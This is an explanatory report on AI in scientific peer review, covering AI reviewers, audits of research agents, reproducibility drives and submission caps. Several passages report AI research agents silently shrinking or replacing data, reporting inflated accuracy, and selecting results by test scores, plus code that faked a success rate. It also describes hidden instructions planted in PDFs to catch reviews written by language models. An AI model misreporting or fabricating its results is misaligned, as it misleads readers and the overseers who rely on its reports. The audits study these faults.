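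The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers in its main track. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the follow-up survey. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody else had considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and contain technical errors. Authors may have preferred the AI reviews partly because none recommended rejection.

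### AI scores at ICLR 2026

A text detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues took the 8,015 papers that had at least one of these reviews and at least one written by a person, with or without AI help. They compared how well each kind of score predicted the conference's decision. If one picks an accepted paper and a rejected one at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

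The comparison probably favours people. Papers had about four reviews each and most were human, so the human average usually combined more opinions and depended less on luck. Area chairs also saw the reviews before deciding, and may have discounted any that sounded machine-written. The AI scores contained some information, but they were overall ratings, so that information could have been mostly about soundness.

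Baumann and colleagues also generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's averaged 6.1, while the human reviewers' scores had averaged 4.3. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. Many of the questions in the AI reviews would have suited any paper, like the busy reviewer's first attempt at the bicycle paper in the previous section. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

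AI reviewers' scores can also rise when the research stays the same. The team had language models rewrite the 60 papers without any new experiments, and scores went up by an average of 0.45 points. Most of the changes were to style, such as adding cautious or emphatic words. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so the test didn't isolate the effect of wording. In other tests, AI reviewers have accepted papers that were entirely fabricated.

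Good editing raises human reviewers' marks too, as the New Zealand experiment showed. But reviewers differ in what they like, and an author doesn't know who will read the paper. Baumann and colleagues point out that if a conference scored every paper with the same model, one way of rewriting could raise every paper's score.

### Tools that search earlier work

Nobody can tell from a paper alone whether its idea is new, so some AI reviewers search the literature first. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that divides the work among several agents.

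1. One agent reduces the paper to its main claims, its method and its evidence.
2. Another identifies the subfield and searches for earlier work, then looks for gaps in the results and searches again. It leaves out anything that appeared after the paper's submission date, and keeps only papers from leading conferences or arXiv.
3. A "historian" agent turns the results into a chronological account of the subfield. A "baseline scout" looks for rival methods and datasets that the authors left out.
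4. For each contribution that the paper claims, an agent writes a sceptical question and another agent searches for the answer. Other questions concern soundness, and the system answers those from the paper itself.
5. A final agent writes the review from these answers, following the conference's guidelines.

One review costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes. For the bicycle paper, the system might check whether anyone had already added hourly weather data to this kind of forecast. To do this well, it would need to find the earlier study of taxis. If that study had appeared only in a transport journal, the filter in the second step would remove it, and the review might describe the idea as new.

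An AI tool that searches for earlier studies is better at exposing borrowed ideas than at confirming that an idea is new. If it finds an earlier study, the reviewer can open it and check whether it contains the same idea, but if it finds nothing, the search may simply have missed one.

Goyal and colleagues tested ScholarPeer on about 1,800 ICLR submissions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare its reviews with those of other systems. In assessing significance, ScholarPeer beat its own underlying model with ordinary web search in 72% of comparisons and lost in 15%. Experts who didn't know which system wrote each review also preferred ScholarPeer's, in comparisons on 20 papers for each rival system.

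These tests measured which review a judge preferred, not how often the system correctly identified what was new. A model acting as judge may prefer a review that cites specific earlier papers without checking whether those papers contain the same idea. The extra searching also made little difference to the final verdict. ScholarPeer's scores correlated with human rankings of the papers at 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the same model with ordinary search.

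A more useful test would include papers whose ideas came from known sources and measure how often the tool found those sources. Gupta and Pruthi's confirmed cases of borrowing would be suitable.

### Choosing between research proposals

A model can judge a finished paper on much besides its idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals, which have no results to check. A language model had written the proposals, which were for research in AI safety, a field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. From each pair, the models had to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

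The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average and would reach 60% in about one attempt in 25. Because several models were tested, the chance that at least one would reach 60% by guessing is higher, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on other tasks. Each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell from this test whether newer models judge proposals better than older ones.

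The human figure is also an estimate. It assumes that a different researcher scored each proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but the team had selected these pairs because the researchers felt sure. On a wider set of pairs, before any discussion, estimated agreement was only 53%. A human reviewer's first impression may not be much better than a model's, and the researchers' advantage may come largely from talking to each other and knowing when they were confident.

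Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research is discussed, objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

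### Whether newer models will close the gap

Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Since GPT-4o refereed the finance papers, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so it may eventually be able to judge contribution too. But people had already decided that those problems mattered, and a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at choosing them.

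Direct comparisons of older and newer AI reviewers are inconclusive. In the finance study, GPT-5's significance score did better than GPT-4o's, but the difference could be luck. Kim and colleagues turned 78 of their papers into an automated test, which gives a combined mark for how many of an AI reviewer's criticisms are good and how many of the human reviewers' good criticisms the AI also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 (50.5 and 50.9 out of 100), while GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 (41.4 and 47.4). A larger share of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good, but it made fewer of them. When the instructions allowed it 15 criticisms instead of five, its mark rose to 58.6, a bigger change than between the neighbouring versions of either model.

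Training a model specifically to judge research may help more than waiting for a better general one. In *TastyBench*, an early test, leading models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a model trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, with citations as the measure of impact. It beat GPT-5.2 at judging which research would have more impact. But citations partly measure popularity, so a journal that used such a model might favour fashionable topics, which an agent can easily choose.

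Studies disagree about where models are weak at coming up with research ideas. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This resembles the split between soundness and contribution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The models often proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

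The two studies measured different things. A model with a better idea than anyone in the field would do well with Hall and Myers but badly on *IdeaTaste*, which rewards matching what people did. This doesn't seem to be why the models fell short, because experts who read the proposals blind gave the lowest marks to the ones whose ideas appeared in no human paper. In any case, someone can be good at judging questions without being good at thinking of them.

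Most of these tests would not show whether a model had become better than people at judging contribution. They measure agreement with reviewers, editors or researchers, so a model would score lower for being right when they were wrong. Tests that use papers with known faults avoid this problem. Tests that use old papers whose importance became clear only later would also avoid it, provided the model had not been trained on text about them.

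Baumann and colleagues argue that better models still wouldn't justify automatic reviewing, because someone has to be accountable for the decisions. They also point out that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when an editor combines their reviews, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistake about every paper. This objection seems stronger for contribution than for soundness. It doesn't matter if every copy finds the same real error in a proof, but if every copy undervalues the same kind of unusual question, a whole field could stop publishing work on it.

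### What reviewers may do with AI

Venues differ widely in what they allow. Most of the rules below come from a list that Lu, Luo and Yu compiled at the end of September 2026.

| Venue | What reviewers may use AI for |
|---|---|
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | Nothing |
| *The Accounting Review* | Improving the language of a report, with disclosure |
| *Journal of Financial Economics* | Improving language and searching the literature, with disclosure, but without uploading any part of the manuscript |
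| *Journal of Finance* | Drafting or editing a report and looking up references, if the reviewer checks the output |
| ICLR 2026 | Writing reviews, with disclosure |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing, or understanding the paper and polishing the review, depending on the authors' choice |

Even the more permissive journals in finance and economics expect the reviewer to make the assessment and use AI only for clerical help. But the evidence suggests that AI reviewers are most useful for checking methods, statistics and code. These checks require the full manuscript, which several journals forbid reviewers to upload. Lu, Luo and Yu suggest that a journal could run the checks itself under its own confidentiality terms. Authors could also run them before they submit, since no rule forbids it.

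Bans on AI reviewers are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 had reviewers agree in advance to one of two policies, and used watermarked PDFs to catch those who broke the stricter one. The PDFs contained hidden instructions that a person wouldn't notice but that would leave a recognisable trace in a language model's review. Baumann and colleagues, citing the organisers' account, report that the conference found violations in about 1% of all reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of submissions.

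The watermark probably missed most of the use. Lu, Luo and Yu cite a randomised comparison at the same conference in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a model. Some may only have asked it to explain a term or tidy a sentence, which would leave no trace of the watermark. The choice between a ban and limited use had almost no effect on review scores or decisions. This doesn't show that AI judges papers as well as people do, because neither policy allowed a model to do the judging, and the two groups' behaviour differed less than their rules did.

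An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should give better evidence of how AI help affects reviews. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with a language model they can use as they like, or with a model that gives structured help. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help.

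## Is the manuscript enough to judge by?

A manuscript contains only what its authors chose to report. Reviewers can check a proof on the page, but several serious faults in an agent's experiments can go unnoticed in the text.

### Faults that a finished text can hide

A benchmark is a standard dataset or test on which researchers compare methods. An author who tries a new method on eight benchmarks can report only the three where it beat the other methods. The three results are real, but the reader doesn't learn about the other five.

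Researchers train a model on one part of their data and test it on another, the test set, which the model should not have seen. If test examples leak into the training data, the model can memorise the answers. The manuscript may still describe a proper separation, because its author or agent believes the code made one.

A badly chosen metric, or way of scoring results, can make a useless method look good. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate.

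**Results selected after the fact.** Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. The chance that at least one of ten independent tests finds an apparent effect is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If 50 independent tests are run at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. A paper that reports only the successful test leads readers to think the chance was 5%.

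The same thing happens with small gains in accuracy. The student's image classifier from the opening section gained 0.4 percentage points. If luck typically moves a score by 0.3 points, the best of ten equally good versions will beat their average by nearly half a point.

An agent can try many more versions overnight than a person could, and it may select the best result without anyone having decided to.

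### An audit of two research agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for these faults in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the freer version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to find a way to predict which rows would be accepted, test it and write a paper. Because the team made the data, it could design a separate test for each fault. An earlier version of the study (2025), under the same title, gives the detailed results.

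- **Benchmarks:** The team offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were. When The AI Scientist couldn't see the best known score for each dataset, 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels. When it could, 47% did.
- **Test data:** The team secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so an honest method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system clearly peeked at the test answers. But both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after cutting down or replacing the data.
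- **Metrics:** The team supplied two equally valid metrics. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one its instructions listed first. The AI Scientist ignored both in 16 of 40 runs and reported something else. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was deliberately picking the more flattering number.
- **Selection:** Each system uses a language model to choose which of its experiments to pursue or report. The team gave this model five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one that had looked worst in development now had the best test score. The AI Scientist had never chosen that experiment before the swap, and now chose it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory changed its choices too, though less often.

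The selection fault occurs because the model making the choice has access to the test scores. Even a careful user of either system would get papers with this fault.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. They collected equal numbers of research projects with and without each fault, and included undisclosed changes to the data as a fifth category of fault. Poor benchmark choices and selection after the fact had occurred naturally. Leaked data and misused metrics were rare or absent, so the team planted them by altering normal projects. Some of the undisclosed data changes were natural and others were planted.

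The auditor was a language model with instructions for finding each fault. When it judged from the manuscript alone whether a project had the fault, it was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also had the code and full logs, it was right 81.5% of the time.

Part of this difference may come from how the team planted the faults. The earlier version describes altering a project's code and logs to create leaked data, but doesn't mention changing the manuscript. If the manuscripts stayed the same, no auditor could have found those faults by reading them, though a real leak might at least produce a suspiciously high score. The audit also didn't test human reviewers, and a specialist might notice that a paper had avoided a well-known benchmark. There is good evidence that records help, but it is uncertain how much they would help an ordinary reviewer.

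The auditor also raised false alarms. The earlier version covered four faults and had lower accuracy (51.4% without records and 74.0% with them). In that version, the auditor with records detected 78% of faulty projects but also flagged 30% of clean ones. If a fifth of real papers had a particular fault, about 60% of the auditor's flags would be wrong, so a flag is better used to prompt a check of the code than to reject a paper.

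Some faults leave traces in the manuscript. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes software that detects AI-invented tables by looking for mismatches between their text and their numbers. The software raised few false alarms in tests, but its makers recommend it only for choosing which papers to check by hand. It is unlikely to help when the numbers are real but the author has left out the unfavourable ones.

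### Requiring code, data and logs

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every agent-written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 agent systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released either step-by-step logs or the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), no major journal required such logs in July.

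Checking a paper's results against its code can reveal many contradictions. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 results from 144 AI-written papers. The agent first compared each result with the code and saved files, then ran the code if it still couldn't decide. It confirmed 50.0% of the results, found that 21.2% contradicted the code or data, and couldn't settle the other 28.8%. Experts examined 144 of the reported contradictions and confirmed 142. Nobody searched for contradictions the agent had missed, so the true share of contradicted results could be higher.

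One paper from the Agents4Science conference reported that its method succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, give or take 4.5 points. The code produced this result by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of measuring success, so even the margin of error looked realistic. A reviewer who read only the manuscript would have had no reason to doubt the number.

Chen and colleagues call all these contradictions fabrications, but the category also includes ordinary programming mistakes. Contradictions were much more common in papers from older systems than in those from FARS, which Tang and colleagues built to preserve its code, logs and results. Only three of 30 FARS papers had any. At Agents4Science, 16 of 27 accepted papers and 22 of 27 rejected ones had them. The accepted papers may look better than they were, because the agent couldn't reach a verdict on about two-thirds of their results,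 compared with a sixth for the rejected papers. A journal that only penalises contradictions would therefore reward authors for submitting incomplete code.

The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 14% of the contradicted results, usually because the paper was inconsistent with itself.

Finding a number in an agent's files doesn't prove that it is right. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted at least 87% of these.

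The team's own program also checks whether the words around a number identify the right result. It certified 85 numbers, and people judged 78 of them correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it checked, and most of the others were also correctly sourced. An editor who treated every uncertified number as false would wrongly accuse many authors.

An agent can leave thousands of log entries, more than a volunteer reviewer could read. In practice, software would do most of the reading, so the verdict would depend on which software was used. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model judge the integrity of 30 papers under the same rules, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

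Fabricated records are a harder problem. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) cites a tool that makes later changes to an agent's logs detectable. This would stop an author from deleting a failed run unnoticed, but not from doing 49 runs with logging turned off and recording only the fiftieth.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the venue run the code itself. Authors would submit their code and a list of claims, and the venue would execute the code and generate the description that reviewers read. Authors could correct the code or its documentation but couldn't rewrite the description. This would also remove the advantage of a persuasive introduction. But some introductions are persuasive because the question matters, and authors would have trouble explaining why it matters through code.

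*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) would go further and make the records the main publication, with the paper as a summary. Its proposed package keeps failed experiments and rejected hypotheses, which software records as the work goes on. With such a package, readers of the finance papers that offered several theories for the same result could see that the theories came after the data. Other researchers could also avoid repeating the failures.

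### Rerunning the experiments

Until recently, repeating someone else's experiment took too long for peer review. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 volunteers used coding agents to rerun papers that ICML had accepted. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge checked the volunteers' work.

| Outcome | Papers |
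|---|---|
| At least one claim confirmed | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim refuted or contested | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

The categories overlap. Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive because code or data was missing, or because the volunteers had the resources to run only a small version of the experiment. The confirmed faults included a wrong theorem and a program that optimised something different from what its paper described. Several authors accepted the findings and began making corrections.

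Some of the refutations were wrong. Hugging Face (2026), the company that organised the event, gave two points for either fully reproducing a claim or fully refuting it. This removes the incentive to confirm everything, but a participant could still gain from a hasty refutation if the automated judge missed the error. A journal that used such reruns would need to let authors reply before it decided.

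The computing was cheap. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 of credit each, or $15,000 in total, not counting people's time or the cost of their agents. Experiments on large models would cost far more, and agents can't rerun clinical trials.

Authors could make reruns more conclusive by stating what their code is supposed to reproduce. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that gives these statements to an agent, which uses them to decide when to ask the authors for an explanation or a change. If the agent can't find the code for a table, it might then learn from the authors that the data are confidential, instead of recording a failure.

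A successful rerun can also confirm a result that means very little. *ScientistOne* describes a program whose score was reproducible but came from a loophole in the scoring software. The program solved a different problem from the one the benchmark intended. Someone has to read the code to notice such a loophole.

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose paying people to check published claims, whether the checks confirm or refute them. Forecasts of which claims will fail would help direct the money. They warn that the scheme could favour small, easily tested claims over difficult and important ones. This risk seems serious because an agent can produce easily tested claims in any quantity.

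### Agreeing to publish before the results exist

With Registered Reports, a journal approves the study plan before the results are known and agrees to publish any result, so the author gains little by reporting only the successes.

The best evidence on Registered Reports comes from psychology. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so ordinary journals were probably missing many negative results. Selection for positive results doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and authors may choose the format for riskier ideas.

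Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to assess 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary articles. The Registered Reports scored higher for rigour and overall quality, and about the same for novelty and creativity. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format, which would account for some of the difference. Still, the study found no sign that approving plans in advance leads journals to publish duller work.

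People wrote all of these papers. An agent could more easily finish a study before submitting the plan for it. A conference could prevent this by keeping the test data secret until it has approved the method. Liu and colleagues suggest having AI check whether the finished paper follows the agreed plan, while people judge whether the question matters and whether any changes were justified.

The format also takes longer because reviewers assess the work twice, and ICML allows only about three months between submission and decision. The format doesn't suit theory well, because mathematicians often don't know what they will prove until they have proved it. Liu and colleagues propose that theorists commit to milestones instead.

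If reviewers overrated a plan, as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, a journal that had promised publication would still have to publish the paper. It would at least be publishing the disappointing results honestly.

### Questioning the authors

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining authors on their research papers, much as doctoral students have long had to defend their theses in person. An author uploads the manuscript and says which parts they contributed. Software generates an exam on those parts, the author takes it under supervision, and the institution receives a report on the answers. The exam is meant to measure whether the author knows enough to check the work critically, so an author who let an agent write the paper could still pass by studying it properly.

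Supervision is essential when authors answer questions about their paper, because they could otherwise paste the questions into a chatbot. For the same reason, the usual written reply to reviewers no longer proves that an author understands the paper.

Good questions would go beyond the text. The student with the image classifier might have to say which result would have shown that the new part was useless. A member of the hospital team could explain why they began to suspect the sink drains and what they ruled out first. Someone who had only read the team's paper would find this harder to explain.

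Live interviews would take a lot of time. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026. Half an hour for each would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. A conference could save most of that time by questioning only authors whose papers it was about to accept. Someone other than the reviewers would have to ask the questions, to keep the authors anonymous. Live questions would also disadvantage nervous people and second-language speakers, just when language models have made it easier for second-language speakers to write in English.

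Examining authors on their papers could stop people from submitting work they don't understand, and editors would know that the authors could answer readers' questions. But it would be a weak test of the research itself, because an author may completely understand a shallow paper, and an honest author can miss a bug in the code.

### Fields without records, and questions that don't matter

A philosophy paper may have no records behind it except prompts and drafts, and a bad argument isn't better for having gone through many drafts. For its position papers, NeurIPS relied on a rule about human writing. The track's chairs thought that heavy use of AI in argumentative work had little benefit for the research community, and warned that slick machine text can depart from what the authors meant. That rule addresses authorship, and reviewers still have to judge the argument from the manuscript.

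Researchers in other fields have records they can't share. A hospital can't publish its patients' files, and a company may refuse to release its software. A journal could send an approved auditor to inspect such records, but this would be slow, and small journals couldn't afford it.

Reviewers can learn little about a paper's importance from even perfect records. The chemist who counted semicolons could submit every article, every line of code and a plan dated before the count began. An agent could rerun the analysis and get the same 3%, and the chemist could answer any question about it, but a reviewer would still have to ask who needed the result.

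## Do limits on submissions protect careful reviewing?

Finding out who needs a result takes time, and reviewers have more papers to read every year. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, then jumped to 30,709 a year later, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. They estimate that the 2026 papers took 184,000 hours of experts' time, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. About three-quarters of those hours went to papers that the conference rejected.

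ICLR is growing even faster. ICLR (2026) reported in March that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, about four per submission. The 2027 conference has about 60,000 submissions, according to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, Voss (2026) puts the number of submissions to ICML 2026 at 24,661.

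More papers don't have to lead to worse reviews if there are also more reviewers. Verma reports that AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, but its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. Finding reviewers who know the subject is harder. ICLR observes that much of the recent growth comes from papers with no author who is qualified to review.

It is hard to show that the load has already made reviewing worse. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about as often in 2021 as in 2014, and Huang's simulations showed no robust trend at ICLR up to 2025. However, steady agreement doesn't prove that reviewers still read carefully.

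### How cheap papers and quick reviews encourage each other

If reviewers are overloaded with papers that take little effort to write, they have more reason to skim, which gives authors more reason to write such papers. Liu and colleagues modeled this feedback mathematically. In their model, authors either plan their research mainly to get it accepted or explore a question whose reward is less certain, and reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of merit.

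Let x be the share of authors who are acceptance-seeking and y the share of reviews that are superficial. The model has two equations:

Advantage of acceptance-seeking over exploratory research = α + βy

Advantage of superficial over careful reviewing = γ + κx

α is the advantage of acceptance-seeking research when every review is careful. It is what authors save by doing easier work, minus what they lose when careful reviewers reject their papers. β is how much this advantage grows as reviews become superficial. For reviewers, γ is the time saved by skimming when no author is acceptance-seeking, minus whatever reviewers would gain from judging well. κ is how much more attractive skimming becomes as acceptance-seeking authors add to the workload.

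There is some reason to think β is positive. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two accepted nearly two-thirds. If a reviewer accepts everything, authors have no reason to do the more demanding kind of research.

The model has two stable outcomes when β and κ are positive and

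α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

Under the first condition, authors do better with exploratory research when all reviews are careful, and with acceptance-seeking research when all reviews are superficial. Under the second, reviewers do better to read carefully when all authors are exploratory, and to skim when all are acceptance-seeking. A field can then settle into exploratory research with careful reviews, or into acceptance-seeking research with superficial ones. Nobody can escape the second outcome alone, because an author who switches still gets superficial reviews, and a reviewer who switches still has the same pile of papers.

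Suppose that α and γ are both −1, β and κ are both 2, and authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed. People gradually copy whichever practice pays better, so the shares change at these rates:

Change in x = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

Change in y = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

If x + y = 1, the two changes cancel and the total stays at 1. The field ends up with exploratory research and careful reviews if the total starts below 1, and with the opposite if it starts above 1.

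For example, if 70% of authors are acceptance-seeking and 20% of reviews are superficial, the total is 0.9 and the field recovers. If 40% of reviews are superficial, the total is 1.1 and it doesn't. In both cases, authors start to abandon acceptance-seeking research while overloaded reviewers start to skim. In the second case, more than half of reviews become superficial before enough authors have changed, and acceptance-seeking research becomes worthwhile again.

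Lowering κ makes recovery easier. If κ falls from 2 to 1.25, reviewers do better by skimming only when more than 80% of authors are acceptance-seeking, up from 50%. A field that starts with both shares at 60% would deteriorate if κ were 2 but recover if it were 1.25. If κ is below 1, reviewers do better by reviewing carefully even when every author is acceptance-seeking, so the bad outcome can't last.

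A conference could lower κ by recruiting more reviewers, making claims easier to check, or limiting how many papers each author submits. A limit might also change authors' incentives directly. In one of Liu and colleagues' variants, acceptance-seeking authors submit two papers for every one by an exploratory author, which makes acceptance-seeking research advantageous even when all reviews are careful.

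The model is illustrative. Liu and colleagues didn't fit it to data, its units of time don't correspond to months or years, and the round numbers in this example are invented. If the number of good reviewers grew as fast as the number of papers, κ could be zero and there would be no loop.

### arXiv's limits

The preprint server arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but it has about 300 volunteer moderators who check that submissions meet a minimum standard, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. It has tightened its rules several times:

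- In autumn 2025 it began to require proof of acceptance elsewhere for review articles and position papers in computer science. Many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, as The Decoder reported.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) quotes the standard of proof as "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist.
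- On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with at most three under consideration at once.

arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

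arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, but submissions had already been growing by an average of about 3% a month, and October has an extra day. There is therefore no sign that the cap reduced the total, though one month is too short to be sure. The total may also be the wrong measure, because the cap could have stopped the few authors who took up most of the moderators' time. Shorter delays for everyone else would be better evidence that the cap works.

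Rejected papers count towards the cap, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes in a summary of the rules. Co-authors can therefore get around the cap by taking turns submitting, which the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. Four people who write everything together could still post eight papers a month by submitting two each.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its volunteers' available time set the pace of science. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may have a new result every few days, and Avasthi considers this human science as long as a person chooses the questions and judges the answers. Cutts's response to this kind of objection is that publishing more is not the same as making progress. Both have a point. An author with five small results from one study could probably combine them into a better paper,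 but one with three unrelated discoveries would have to hold one back.

### Caps on each author

Several journals and conferences have introduced submission caps and, unlike arXiv, count every paper a person has co-written toward the cap. Arbuzov and colleagues give the limits for ICLR and for CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

| Venue | Maximum per author |
|---|---|
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 3 in any 12 months, with a fourth on request |
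| STOC 2027 | 5 |
| AISTATS 2027 | 12, or 3 without a past paper at a major machine-learning conference |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 |

The highest caps affect almost nobody. By ICLR's count, fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than 20 papers the previous year. ICLR announced its cap in September 2026, and submissions still roughly tripled.

The political science journal's cap is much tighter. Its submissions had risen by 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent it six manuscripts in four months. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) argues that readers will lose very little, because the editors know of nobody who has published more than three articles there in a year. This is a good argument that the cap won't harm the journal's contents, but it doesn't quite answer the authors' complaint, because an author whose three papers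 are all rejected can't send a better one until the following year, except by using the waiver.

ICLR 2027 also limits anyone without a publication at a major venue to one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effects of such rules. In their simulation, each paper has a true quality, and each review measures it with random error, sized to match the disagreements in the NeurIPS experiments. They ran three rounds of the conference, so that some authors gained a past acceptance, and compared ICLR's rule with two stricter ones.

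| Rule | Papers blocked | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for newcomers | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| No entry without a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

Both rules based on a past acceptance mainly affected the newest authors, who made up about 29% of the simulated authors. The rules also did little to pick out the better authors. Those with a past acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest, because the same unreliable reviews had decided who was accepted. This supports the objection that such rules reward reputation.

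The simulation is less convincing as evidence that caps don't help reviewers. It contains no low-effort papers, which are the main reason for having caps. It also makes every review equally accurate however many papers there are, whereas supporters of caps hope that reviewers with fewer papers will read each one better. Even without that effect, a cap of two papers per lead author would free enough time to give each remaining paper four reviews instead of three.

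*How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) explains that caps can also hurt junior researchers. If a professor supervises many projects and reaches the limit, a student on one of them may be unable to submit their only paper. At AISTATS, this depends partly on luck, because the conference desk-rejects papers at random until every author is within the limit.

Shah proposes charging each author less for a paper with more authors. The simplest way would be to divide the cost equally, so that a paper with five authors uses a fifth of a submission from each author's allowance. But then an author with an allowance of two could add four names to every paper and submit ten. Shah's formula makes this unprofitable. A paper with a authors costs each of them

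N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a

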